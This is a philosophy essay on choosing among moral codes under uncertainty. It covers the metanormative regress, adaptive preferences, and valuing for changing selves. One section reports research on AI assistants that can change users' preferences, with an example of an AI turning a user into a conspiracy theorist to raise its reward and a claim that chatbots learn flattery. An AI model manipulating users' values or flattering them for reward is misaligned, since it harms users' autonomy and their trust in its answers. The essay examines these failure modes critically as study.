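| Borda count, weighted by credence | 0.429 |
| Raw scores | 0.474 |

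All four methods select the Rights code when the credence is 0.4 and the Priority code when it is 0.5. So with this list of outcomes and these units, a modest change in credence affects the result more than the choice of method does.

Credences should depend on the arguments for each theory, so they needn't be arbitrary. Someone who raised her credence in the Priority code just to make it win would be deceiving herself. But the society has to assess those arguments before it compares any outcomes, and the comparison doesn't help it do so. Two people who accept the same method and the same predictions will still adopt different codes if one finds the Priority code more convincing.

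Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should also depend on the situation, and even on which option we are judging. They imagine a firefighting robot that can save only one of two rooms in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The left room contains insulin that may save many lives if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot evaluates its options by two theories. Under act utilitarianism it always calculates the consequences, while under two-level utilitarianism it follows a rule when it has one and otherwise calculates.

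The robot has too little computing power to predict consequences well, so any evaluation based on calculation gets a reliability of 0.1. Two-level utilitarianism includes a rule that the robot should save lives wherever possible. Szabo and Modgil apply this rule to the patient but not to the insulin, so the theory's evaluation of the right room gets a reliability of 1. They multiply each theory's starting credence (0.6 for act utilitarianism, 0.4 for two-level) by its reliability, then rescale the results so that the credences for each room add up to 1.

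| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room higher, but the robot goes to the right room. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one option above another whenever every theory does. With the starting credences, the left room would have won 2.2 to 1.2. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can produce the same violation.

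They don't regard this as a flaw, and compare it to Simpson's paradox. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. In the same way, the right room wins because the theory that gives high scores to both rooms has more weight when the robot judges that room.

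The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the robot should go to the right room. If the society accepted such a result, it would give up unanimity, the one standard to which no believer in any of the codes could object. Accepting the result also seems unnecessary. If the robot can't predict how long the blockade will last, it should be less sure how many people the insulin would save, but this uncertainty about an outcome doesn't make act utilitarianism any less likely to be true.

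## What settles which method of combination to use?

Equal variance favoured the Priority code and the raw scores favoured the Rights code, so the society has to choose a method of combining the codes. People can be as unsure about methods as they are about codes. If they use a further method to choose between them, they can be unsure about that one too.

This is the metanormative regress. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney uses it to argue that at least one rule binds people whatever they believe about it.

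### The regress, premise by premise

Tarsney uses "norm" to mean a rule that sorts options into permissible and impermissible. His argument is about norms of rationality, which govern how people should respond to their beliefs. A first-order norm depends only on a person's beliefs about non-moral facts, such as how many people a policy would help. A second-order norm also depends on her beliefs about which moral theories are true, so the methods for combining codes are second-order norms. A third-order norm depends on her beliefs about second-order norms, and so on.

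Internalists hold that a norm applies to someone only if she has enough confidence in the norm or in its verdict. Externalists hold that at least one norm applies to people regardless. Tarsney argues against internalism by imagining a person who immediately sees every logical consequence of her beliefs but may still be unsure about morality.

1. She may rationally choose an option only if some true norm permits it and her beliefs make that norm apply to her.
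2. Suppose internalism is true, and she has some credence in a rival norm of the same order that forbids the option. Then the norm that permits it doesn't apply to her, unless a true higher-order norm permits the option in light of her doubt and applies to her.
3. So if she has such doubts at every order up to some point, her permission has to come from a higher order at which she has none.
4. For any option, and at every order, rationality requires her to have some credence in a norm that forbids it.
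5. So if internalism is true, a perfectly reasonable person may never choose anything.
6. But such a person can at least sometimes make a fully rational choice.
7. Therefore internalism is false.

If all the premises hold, some norm binds even people who doubt or reject it. The argument doesn't establish which norm that is or which order it belongs to.

The second and fourth steps are the most open to dispute. The second assumes that we can't guide our behaviour by a norm we doubt until we have taken the doubt into account. The fourth requires modesty about moral principles. In his dissertation, *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), Tarsney supports this modesty by pointing out that thoughtful people have disagreed about morality for centuries, and that our ancestors were confident about practices we now find repugnant, such as slavery. The argument also works with a weaker fourth step. Even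 if it were unreasonable to have doubts at every order, we might think that having them shouldn't paralyse us completely.

Tarsney thinks the conclusion also applies to real people, who can't reason without limit. Internalism demands more deliberation than externalism, so it would be odd if internalism applied only to those less able to deliberate.

He also has a shorter argument that doesn't rely on a regress. Suppose a norm applies only to people whose credence in its verdict is at least 0.5. A woman with credence 0.47 that rationality requires her to see a doctor could then conclude with certainty that it doesn't. That can't be good reasoning. People can be wrong about what is rational, so a true account of rationality must apply to some people who reject it. Brian Weatherson makes a similar point in a book on externalism. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Normative Externalism*,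 his point is that internalists end up with either a radical subjectivism or an external principle of their own. The debate is still open, and Bradley (2025) defends a version of internalism.

### Waiting for the methods to agree

The regress would do no harm if the methods eventually agreed. Philip Trammell has proved that under certain conditions they must.

Suppose two methods value adopting a code at 10 and 4. People don't know which method is right, so they consider two ways of handling that doubt. One gives the higher figure two-thirds of the weight and the other gives it one-third, which produces values of 8 and 6. At the next level, the higher value gets 60 per cent of the weight under one approach and 40 per cent under the other, which produces 7.2 and 6.8. If the compromises continue like this, the values approach 7.

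People may not have to follow the series very far. If every method values the alternative at 7.5, their rankings differ at the first two levels. At the third, they all rank the alternative higher, and no later compromise can change that.

As Tarsney describes the result, it depends on four assumptions:

- People have credence in only finitely many norms at each level.
- Each norm gives a verdict on every option.
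- Each norm gives scores, and every level uses the same cardinal scale.
- Each norm compromises, so that its score for an option lies strictly between the highest and lowest scores from the level below, unless those are equal.

The shared scale matters most. If each level had its own scale, we could multiply 8 and 6 by 3 and subtract 14 to get 10 and 4 again, and this would only be a change of units. We then couldn't say that the disagreement had become smaller. The comparisons that were so hard to make between moral codes would therefore have to be possible at every level.

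Even with a shared scale, a gap can keep shrinking without closing. A gap that goes from 2 to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on will never fall below 1. Trammell's proof deals with this by adding further levels after all the finite ones, and Tarsney points out that agreement at a finite level would require more assumptions.

The last condition excludes methods that many philosophers take seriously. My Favourite Theory doesn't compromise, because it adopts one theory's verdict and ignores the rest. A method that doesn't compromise can also determine the result even when people have little confidence in it. Suppose that at every level people are 99 per cent confident in averaging the figures from the level below, weighted by credence, and 1 per cent confident in taking the lowest. If averaging gives 10 at first and taking the lowest gives 4, the average is 9.94 at the next level, about 6.2 after a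 hundred levels and about 4.04 after five hundred. If people also have some credence in taking the highest figure, the range stays at 4 to 10 forever.

Convergence comes closest to removing the unexamined standard, since nobody has to pick one method. But the society would have to exclude the methods that don't compromise, for a reason that supporters of those methods could accept. The rule that only compromising methods count is itself an untested standard. Tarsney considers the result important but doubts that it solves the problem in general, partly because a person with unlimited reasoning power would probably have some credence in infinitely many norms.

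### Stopping at a principle of rationality

Tarsney's own solution is to stop at the second order. The enkratic principle requires people to act in line with their beliefs about what they have reason to do. In its simplest form, it requires someone who believes she ought to choose an option to choose it. For people who are unsure, Tarsney uses the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness, which implied that the doctor Susan should split the drug. He holds that the correct version of the principle binds people even if they don't believe it.

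Stopping there would be arbitrary if doubts about the rule were like doubts about morality, but Tarsney thinks they are different. A reason is something that counts for or against an option, and believing that an option is rationally required isn't the same as believing there is a reason to choose it. If being rational means responding well to our beliefs about reasons, then what it is rational for Susan to do depends on her doubts about whether chimpanzees matter, but not on her doubts about the rule for handling those doubts.

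Tarsney compares the codes' stakes on MacAskill's universal scale instead of normalising them. Doubts about the comparison then enter the calculation like any other doubts about morality. Suppose the society thinks there is a 50% chance that the raw scores are correct and a 50% chance that the Priority code's stakes are one and a half times as large as those scores imply. The Rights outcome then averages 29.35 and the Priority outcome 30.5, so the society should adopt the Priority code.

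People can still disagree about how to formulate the principle. Tarsney uses expected choiceworthiness because it is familiar, but he is inclined to favour a rule called stochastic dominance. It forbids an option only if some alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach some level. By the raw scores, the Rights outcome has a 28 per cent chance of being worth 100, and no other outcome is as likely to be worth that much. But the Priority outcome has a 72 per cent chance of being worth at least 30, compared with 28 per cent for the other two, and the Welfare outcome is more likely than the Rights outcome to be worth at least 10. Tarsney believes that the two rules agree closely in normal circumstances, but on these figures alone, stochastic dominance permits all three codes, while maximising expected choiceworthiness permits only the Rights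 code.

In this solution, the unexamined standard is the enkratic principle. The society would adopt a code because the principle, correctly formulated, favoured it, and doubts about the principle wouldn't count. Asking what gives the principle this authority raises Copp's dilemma about supreme standards again, and Tarsney has to answer that some norms don't get their authority from another norm.

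### Stopping at the true moral theory

Other externalists stop sooner. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, argues that what people should do doesn't depend on what they think they should do. In one of his cases, Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle. She is fairly sure it contains syrup, but it might contain arsenic. In another, Martha has studied the arguments about eating meat and is fairly sure that it is permissible. Both are right. Many people would say that each runs a moral risk and should avoid it. Weatherson thinks that Carla acts very wrongly if she uses the bottle, but that Martha may eat her steak.

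One of his arguments is against the principle that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. This principle would explain why Martha should play safe. Suppose she is certain of it and knows what she believes. Since she thinks that eating meat might be wrong, she can deduce that it *is* wrong for her now. So she can't coherently remain almost sure that it is permissible. That is absurd, because it is reasonable to be unsure about a hard question. This is a good objection to that principle, but it doesn't affect Tarsney's. He would say at most that eating the steak was irrational, and Martha can believe that while thinking that it is probably not wrong.

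Harman (2015) reaches a similar view in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty* by considering blame. She argues that if people's moral uncertainty changed what they ought to do, then holding a false moral view would excuse them. One of her examples is a father who refuses to teach his daughter to drive because he has come to suspect that driving is inconsistent with women's proper role. His suspicion doesn't make the refusal right in any interesting sense. Brian Hedden likewise denies that any interesting "ought" depends on uncertainty about fundamental moral facts.

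Andrew Sepielli replies to the example of the father in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* (2017). He says that what matters is how probable a moral claim is, not how confident someone is in it. The father is confident, but the probability that women have such a role is about zero. This answers the example. But when we call a claim probable, we express our own confidence in it, so people who disagree about the codes will also disagree about these probabilities.

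Tarsney's main objection to stopping at the first order uses a case from Abelard Podgorski. You have equal credence in two moral theories, one of which is true. You can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, red and blue. According to one theory, red is worth 1 and blue is worth −2. The other theory reverses these values. The gamble is worth −0.5 on average under either theory, so you should choose the safe option whichever is true. Now suppose you know that the outcome will be red if the first theory is true and blue if the second is. The gamble is then certain to be worth 1. An externalist who stops at the first order still has to recommend the safe option, although you are certain, correctly, that it is worse. If you maximise expected choiceworthiness, you take the gamble.

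If the society stops at the first order, the true moral theory becomes the master code. If the Priority code is true, the society should rank outcomes by the position of the worst-off, even if nobody believes in that code. If the Rights code is true, the society should do whatever that code requires. This may be correct, but it leaves the unexamined standard in place without identifying it. The society learns that one of its candidate codes has authority over the others, which believers in each code already thought, but gets no help in finding out which one.

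### Acting before every level is settled

In practice, people rarely feel stuck in a regress. Sepielli explains why in *Should you look before you leap*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine. He distinguishes conscious uncertainty, which comes with a feeling of having no direction, from the background uncertainty we have about anything we wouldn't bet our lives on. He can play a chord on a guitar without thinking about his background doubts over how the strings are tuned, but on a banjo those doubts are conscious and he has to work the chord out. We need a rule only when our uncertainty is conscious, and conscious uncertainty soon runs out as we move up the levels.

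Sepielli admits that this explains how we manage to act, but not why acting is all right. He imagines a doctor who isn't sure whether a medicine is safe for your child. She would be reckless to prescribe it despite her doubts, and just as reckless to prescribe it because coffee or a rousing song had made her confident. So a society wouldn't justify its method just by ceasing to worry about it.

He still thinks it is better to leap at a higher level than at a lower one. Someone who acts on a moral theory without considering alternatives is already relying on some rule for handling doubt, even if she hasn't noticed. Once she notices the alternatives, ignoring them would give no weight to rules she now thinks might be correct. She can take them into account by going up a level, although she will have to leap eventually.

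Sepielli adds that people can become certain about what to do without becoming certain about any theory. Suppose one moral theory favours option A, and a slightly less probable one favours B and puts more at stake. Following the more probable theory leads to A, while hedging, which takes account of the stakes, leads to B. Suppose also that the person choosing has a credence of 0.8 in hedging and 0.2 in following the more probable theory, and that each rule assigns 10 to the option it favours and −10 to the other. The person can then apply the same two approaches to the choice between these rules. Following the more probable rule leads to hedging, and therefore to B. Hedging between the rules also leads to B, which averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, while A averages −6. The person can therefore choose B without deciding which rule is right at any level. Sepielli admits that agreement is harder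 to reach when there are many options and many rules.

Partial agreement can also help. If every rule ranks A and B above all the other options, a person who chooses A has followed a norm in rejecting those others, though not in rejecting B. The society is in roughly this position, because all the methods it used to combine its three codes ranked the Priority outcome above the Welfare outcome. It can therefore reject the Welfare code without settling on a method, but it would still have to choose between the Priority code and the Rights code without a norm to guide it.

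Sepielli openly accepts that wherever people stop, they rely on a rule they haven't examined. They may not be able to say what the rule is, but they can find out by going up one more level, where they will rely on another unexamined rule. Tarsney objects that even a person with unlimited reasoning power could then never fully meet the demands of rationality. He thinks we should accept this result only if nothing better is available.

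### Is a procedural standard less objectionable?

If the society stops at the enkratic principle, it has a procedural master code. The principle includes no claim about whether welfare or rights matter, and Tarsney regards it as a principle of rationality, not morality.

One advantage of a procedure is that it leaves room for argument. If the society ranks outcomes by total welfare, the Rights code wins however many people come to believe in the Priority code. If the society maximises expected choiceworthiness instead, a believer in the Priority code can hope to change the result by persuading others.

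Each procedure still favours some codes over others, so anyone who knows which ones can decide which code wins by choosing the procedure. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli makes a related complaint about Lockhart's proposal to give every theory the same range. The proposal imposes a comparison that doesn't come from the theories themselves, so what we have reason to do would depend partly on our choice of comparison method, which seems irrelevant to what we ought to do.

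Some moral codes also conflict with the procedure itself. A believer in absolute constraints may hold that no amount of welfare can justify violating someone's rights. If the society gives that view a weight of 0.28 and adds it to the others, she will say that it has already made the mistake she was warning against. A defender of the procedure could reply that the society has to respond to its uncertainty somehow, and that even ignoring it is a response. That is true, but it doesn't show that this procedure is the right response, just as the need to rank outcomes somehow didn't show that total welfare was the right way to rank them.

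The procedure is least objectionable in its weakest form, which requires only that people who are certain they ought to do something do it. Believers in any of the three codes could accept this. But nobody in the society is certain, so the weak form doesn't select a code. To select one, the society has to add a way of weighing theories by their credence and a way of comparing their stakes, and each addition gives some people a reason to object.

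Designers of AI systems face a version of the same problem when they try to avoid choosing arbitrarily among methods for making moral decisions. In *The AI-design regress*, Robinson (2025) argues that existing proposals about where to stop the regress are either too arbitrary or too hard to implement, and offers a new strategy. Like a society choosing a code, the designers are choosing for many people, whereas the enkratic principle applies to one person's beliefs. People convinced of different codes would each satisfy the principle by supporting their own, so it would give them no guidance on what to choose together.

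## Can the people who live under a code rank its outcome?

Instead of relying on theories, the society could let the people who live under a code rank its outcome. They know what their lives are like, and this seems fairer than having a planner rank it by a standard they may not share. The society could predict how many people living under each code would approve of its outcome, then adopt the code with the highest approval.

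Suppose it adds an Acceptance code to the list, which teaches people from childhood to approve of whatever they have.

| Code adopted | Total welfare | Welfare of the worst-off | Rights violations | People who approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare code | 90 | 10 | 40 | 60% |
| Priority code | 70 | 30 | 20 | 80% |
| Rights code | 100 | 5 | 5 | 85% |
| Acceptance code | 40 | 1 | 60 | 99% |

The Acceptance code's outcome comes last by the standards of all three other codes, but it easily wins on approval.

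Each approval figure comes from a different group of people. A moral code changes what people value as well as how they act, so the 99 per cent are judging the Acceptance outcome by values that the Acceptance code gave them. Nobody in these groups has compared two outcomes. The people choosing today could compare all four, but they would use the values they learned from their current code.

### Approval that a code produces

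People have adaptive preferences when they adjust what they want to what they can get. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society when a lack of options may have shaped those wants. Amartya Sen made a similar point about poverty. Someone who has been poor all her life may stop wanting what seems out of reach and learn to enjoy small comforts, so a survey of her satisfaction will understate how badly off she is. Similarly, a person with 1 unit of welfare under the Acceptance code says that all is well.

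We can't dismiss her approval just because her code produced it. Followers of the Rights code also learned from it to value what it provides, and 85 per cent of them approve partly for that reason. Adapting isn't always a mistake, either. Someone with an incurable illness may be wise to stop wanting what she can no longer do, and outsiders would insult her by telling her that her contentment didn't count.

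Elster distinguished between people adapting without noticing and people deliberately changing what they want, for example by taking up meditation to care less about money. This distinction seems to count against the Acceptance code, since its followers never decided to become so easily pleased, but children don't choose what any other moral code teaches them either.

A better objection is that approval under the Acceptance code doesn't depend on how people's lives are going. If a bad harvest cut total welfare from 40 to 20, 99 per cent would still approve, so we can't learn anything about the outcome from that figure. Under the Rights code, approval would presumably fall if violations rose from 5 to 40. The society could therefore ignore approval that stays the same whatever happens.

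This would exclude the Acceptance code but not the slightly subtler Obedience code, whose followers approve when people obey its arbitrary commands and would withdraw their approval if obedience declined. Their approval depends on how things are going, but on the wrong things, and we need some other standard to judge them wrong. Sen's own remedy was to look at what people are able to do and be. That avoids relying on adapted preferences, but somebody then has to decide which abilities matter and how much.

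### Weighing today's values against tomorrow's

The society could count both the values people have now and the values they would come to have. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model people who do this when they choose their own worldviews, which are the outlooks by which they judge their experiences. Someone who is thinking of changing her worldview rates the life that would follow by both the old outlook and the new one:

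value of changing = λ × (rating by her current worldview) + (1 − λ) × (rating by the new worldview)

We can apply this to the society by treating approval percentages as ratings. Suppose the society now lives by the Rights code, and only 10 per cent of its people would approve of the Acceptance outcome if someone described it to them. Keeping the Rights code scores 85 whatever λ is. Adopting the Acceptance code scores 10λ + 99(1 − λ), which is 54.5 if λ is 0.5 and 90.1 if λ is 0.1. The Acceptance code scores higher whenever λ is below about 0.157.

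In the basic model, λ reflects a personal trait that the economists call mindset flexibility, and it is lower for more flexible people. Nobody sets λ, and the economists use it to explain what people do, not to determine how much weight people *ought* to give to values they don't yet have.

Bernheim and colleagues also consider people who can choose how flexible to be in the next period. They assume that one of two worldviews is "happier", meaning that its holder gets more out of every action. People who keep a worldview that still favours their old way of acting then also make themselves as inflexible as possible, which slows their later selves down. But they make this choice with the flexibility they already have, so nobody chooses the first level of flexibility, λ.

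In this version of the model, people who give any weight to their anticipated worldview end up holding the happier one completely, even though they can foresee this. Making themselves inflexible only delays the change. They may change in steps, first adopting enough of the happier worldview to enjoy their old way of acting more, and later giving up that way of acting. A code that made people more satisfied with everything would attract them in a similar way.

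People who don't look ahead move in a similar direction. If they wrongly expect each new worldview to be their last, each change takes them to a worldview that rates its own favoured action more highly than the previous worldview rated its own. They therefore can't return to a worldview they have left, unlike the society that switched back and forth between the codes that valued wealth and leisure. They move towards satisfaction with their own choices, but the model includes no test of whether those choices are good.

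A government can also change people's worldviews. In another result, neither worldview makes people happier in every respect, and the government bans one of two actions for a fixed period. If the ban lasts long enough, people adopt the worldview that favours the other action and keep it after the ban ends. A ruler could therefore win approval for a code by enforcing it for long enough.

When a society chooses a moral code for its descendants, no psychological trait determines λ, the weight given to the judgement of people shaped by the new code. Somebody has to choose that weight, and whether the society adopts the Acceptance code depends on whether they choose 0.1 or 0.2.

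### Sharing the decision with past and future selves

Unlike the economists, Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, wants to know how people should choose when their values may change. He treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, and has her decide for the group:

1. Use her present beliefs to judge how likely each outcome is.
2. Score each outcome by a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves would value it if it came about. The weights add up to 1.
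3. Choose the option with the highest expected score.

Her other selves can't object to the use of her present beliefs, because every self wants accurate beliefs and these are her best attempt at them. They could object if she used only her present values. (The selves' ratings also need a common scale, which raises many of the same difficulties as comparing moral theories.)

Under this rule, each future self rates only the outcome she would live in. Pettigrew illustrates the point with two menus. The first is a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, followed by the sorbet. The second is a pill that makes you hate lemon sorbet, and hate dark chocolate ice cream slightly less, followed by the ice cream. Whichever menu you choose, you will prefer ice cream to sorbet. But you should obviously choose the first, because it gives you something you love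 and the second gives you something you hate.

Comparing codes by their approval figures works in the same way, since the 99 per cent rate the Acceptance outcome and the 85 per cent rate the Rights outcome. This method seems right for desserts, because a good dessert is just one that people enjoy, but believers in the Rights code think there is more to a good society than whether people like it.

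Pettigrew considers an objection of this kind to giving all selves equal weight. In one of his examples, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Police work allows less self-direction, which would frustrate her now, but the training would probably make her value conformity more. Suppose her past and present selves rate police work at 2 and her future police self would rate it at 18, while all her selves rate conservation work at 6. With equal weights, police work scores (2 + 2 + 18)/3, or about 7.3, against 6 for conservation work, so she should join the police. The same result follows whenever her future police self has a weight above 1/4.

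That may be acceptable for a career, but the same numbers could apply to a woman in an oppressive society who can either make it less oppressive or learn to like it. Under equal weights, she should learn to like it. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection and describes such conclusions as unpalatable in many cases and "monstrous" in others.

The objection becomes stronger when a decision affects many generations. Suppose every generation has equal weight, and the first rates the Acceptance outcome at 10 while each later one rates it at 99. Over six generations the Acceptance code averages 84.2, just below the Rights code's 85. Over seven it averages 86.3, so the society should adopt it.

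Pettigrew replies that we can reasonably give more weight to our present self, and to other selves the closer their values are to our present ones. He compares values only over outcomes that could result from the decision, since it doesn't matter if a future self has strange views about something that can't happen. He also draws on Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. The young man signs a document giving the land to the peasants, and makes his wife promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. Years later he has become conservative and asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because in an important sense the older man is not the person she made the promise to.

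This answers the Stoic objection if the society starts with the Rights code. People raised to accept everything have values far from those of the present generation, and if their combined weight is below about 0.84, the society will keep the Rights code however many generations follow. But the reply protects whatever values people have now, including bad ones. In a society that has always believed women should obey men, descendants who reject this belief would have distant values, so their judgement would count for less.

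Burri (2022) makes a similar point with two cases in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10 per cent of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If he favours values close to his present ones, he should sign, which seems right. Fernanda has the same values in the opposite order. She wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later, so by the same reasoning she should spend the money on portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her retired self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, since rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1, but for the same reason it doesn't determine what Fernanda should do.

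Fernanda can use her moral views to set the weights, but a society that is still choosing its moral code can't do the same without assuming the answer. Pettigrew also mentions the idea of giving no weight to selves with impermissible values, such as a future self who has come to value oppression. This has the same problem, because it would exclude the Acceptance code's followers only if the society had already decided that their values were impermissible.

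### An AI assistant that can change what people want

In the cases so far, the people whose values change have been choosing for themselves or their descendants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI system that is supposed to serve someone's preferences and can also change them. It is an early attempt to state the problem exactly and relies on small invented examples.

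Carroll and colleagues start from a standard model called a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. They add the person's state of mind, θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same step may score differently under different θ. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

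Their main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it later does nothing, he goes back to normal. The normal Bob gives being shown the theories a score of −100, and the conspiracy theorist gives it +100.

Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he gives −100 at the first step and +100 at each later one. The total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob will be pleased with the result, although he would have objected at the start.

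We would still face the problem if we treated Bob's state of mind as part of the world and used a single reward function that covers it, because we would still have to choose which Bob's scores count. If the function always uses the scores of the Bob who exists at the time, we get the same result as before.

The paper compares eight objectives the AI could have, each of which gives a different answer about whose scores count.

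| Objective | Whose scores count | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Rules out helping people develop better values than they would have had anyway |
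| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave the development of their values unchanged | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Offers clickbait that pleases now and destroys trust later |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind that the designers consider correct | The designers have to make a moral choice |
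| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind the person could reach | Permits only doing nothing in Bob's case |

ParetoUD resembles the unanimity rule for moral codes. It requires a policy that no possible version of the person ranks below doing nothing. Among such policies, the AI must choose one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. A possible version of Bob who is a conspiracy theorist can therefore veto a policy, even if Bob never becomes a conspiracy theorist.

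An AI that relies on a person's initial values can still change that person, even though this may seem the safest way to prevent manipulation. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. His AI could encourage him, but once he was a poet he would hate it and score every step at −10. An AI that maximised his initial reward would make him a poet and keep encouraging him forever. The natural shifts reward, which uses the values he would have had without the AI, can have the same effect, because Derek would have kept his ambition.

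Planning further ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A longer horizon can reveal that clickbait will eventually drive people away. But Carroll and colleagues prove that under real-time reward, a long enough horizon can also make it worthwhile to change people's values. They assume that the change is permanent and that the person's average score afterwards would be higher than it could ever be without the change. Enough later steps will then outweigh the person's initial dislike of the change, however strong it is.

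Some of these objectives resemble ones already in use. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to using real-time reward. Developers often train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers. This is closer to final reward, because people judge an answer after being exposed to any flattery or misleading claims in it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why chatbots flatter people.

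### The same eight objectives for a society

Carroll and colleagues think their model could also describe a society whose collective preferences change. In the example, the society takes the place of the AI, and "doing nothing" means keeping its present code. Suppose 20 per cent of people raised under the Acceptance code would approve of the Rights outcome if someone described it to them. We can then work out which of the two codes each objective selects, assuming the choice affects at least seven generations.

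| Objective | If the society starts with the Rights code | If it starts with the Acceptance code |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Acceptance | Acceptance |
| Final reward | Acceptance | Acceptance |
| Initial reward | Rights | Acceptance |
| Natural shifts reward | Rights | Acceptance |
| Constrained real-time reward | Rights | Acceptance |
| Myopic reward | Rights | Acceptance |
| ParetoUD | Rights | Acceptance |
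| Privileged reward | Depends on the judges chosen | Depends on the judges chosen |

The first two objectives reward the society for raising people who are easy to please. Under the next five, the society keeps whichever code it already has. Only privileged reward could lead a society to replace the Acceptance code with the Rights code, and only if someone selected judges who would approve of the change.

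Mixing the objectives doesn't help. If we give weight *w* to the people who would live under the new code and 1 − *w* to the present generation, a society that starts with the Acceptance code scores the Rights code at 85*w* + 20(1 − *w*). This is at most 85, while keeping the Acceptance code scores 99, so the society keeps the Acceptance code at every weight.

The argument doesn't depend on these figures. If the judges' values depend on which code the society adopts, a code can win by producing judges who approve of it. If their values don't depend on the choice, someone has to decide whose values to use. Using the present generation's values makes them the permanent standard. Using anyone else's requires a reason to trust those people more. The obvious reason is that their values are better, but the society was trying to find out which values are better.

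The two dangers needn't be equally serious in every case. A society whose values are already fairly good loses little by giving them extra weight, and it can still accept small changes that its descendants will strongly favour. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about AI assistants for a similar reason, since people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. But this optimism relies on people's sense of what is acceptable, and a society that lives by the Acceptance code would find its own arrangements acceptable.

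### Influence that people could accept

The society might do better to ask how people came to approve of a code. Most of us think that a good teacher and a cult leader both change what people value, but that only the teacher does so legitimately. If the society could tell legitimate influence from manipulation, it could count only the approval of people whose values had changed legitimately.

We can't draw this distinction from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that if we keep Bob's scores and change the story, influencing him can seem desirable. Suppose the AI exposes him to difficult music that he can't stand now but would come to love, rather than to conspiracy theories. The model is the same, but many people would think the AI had done him a favour.

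We could say that influence is legitimate if people have accurate information, hear opposing arguments and are free to leave. These conditions don't refer to welfare or rights, and they would probably exclude the 99 per cent, who grew up under the Acceptance code and learned not to complain. But a believer in the Acceptance code would object that encouraging people to question what they have makes them unhappy. She might ask why the society should trust only people brought up in a way her code forbids.

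People could also decide for themselves which changes to their values are legitimate. Bob may dislike conspiracy theories and also dislike the idea of becoming someone who enjoys them, and the second attitude seems a better reason not to change his tastes. The model can't directly represent this second attitude, because its reward functions score what happens to Bob and not the change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding preferences about such changes, which would let Bob object to the change itself.

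## Can preferences about preferences supply the ranking?

Bob's dislike of the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. People also have meta-preferences about how to settle conflicts among their values. Someone might think that fairness should come before comfort, or that a good moral system should be simple. If the society's members already hold views about which values should take priority, the society might not need to look for a standard, because it could learn those views and use them.

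To do that, it first has to find out what people value, and the obvious method is to watch what they do.

### What behaviour can't reveal

Suppose a woman always chooses tea over coffee. The natural explanation is that she prefers tea and is good at getting what she wants, but she would act the same way if she preferred coffee and always chose whatever she liked least. Watching her for longer won't show which explanation is right, because both predict every choice she makes.

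Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function R, which scores what happens by how much she wants it, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions, with all her skills, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits if applying p to R produces exactly what she does. Even if an observer knows what she would do in every situation, any reward function fits when paired with some planner. And if (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), in which her wants are reversed and she is as bad at getting what she wants as she was good at it under (p, R).

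A society that has had few rights violations for centuries may value respect for rights, or it may want as many violations as possible and be very bad at causing them.

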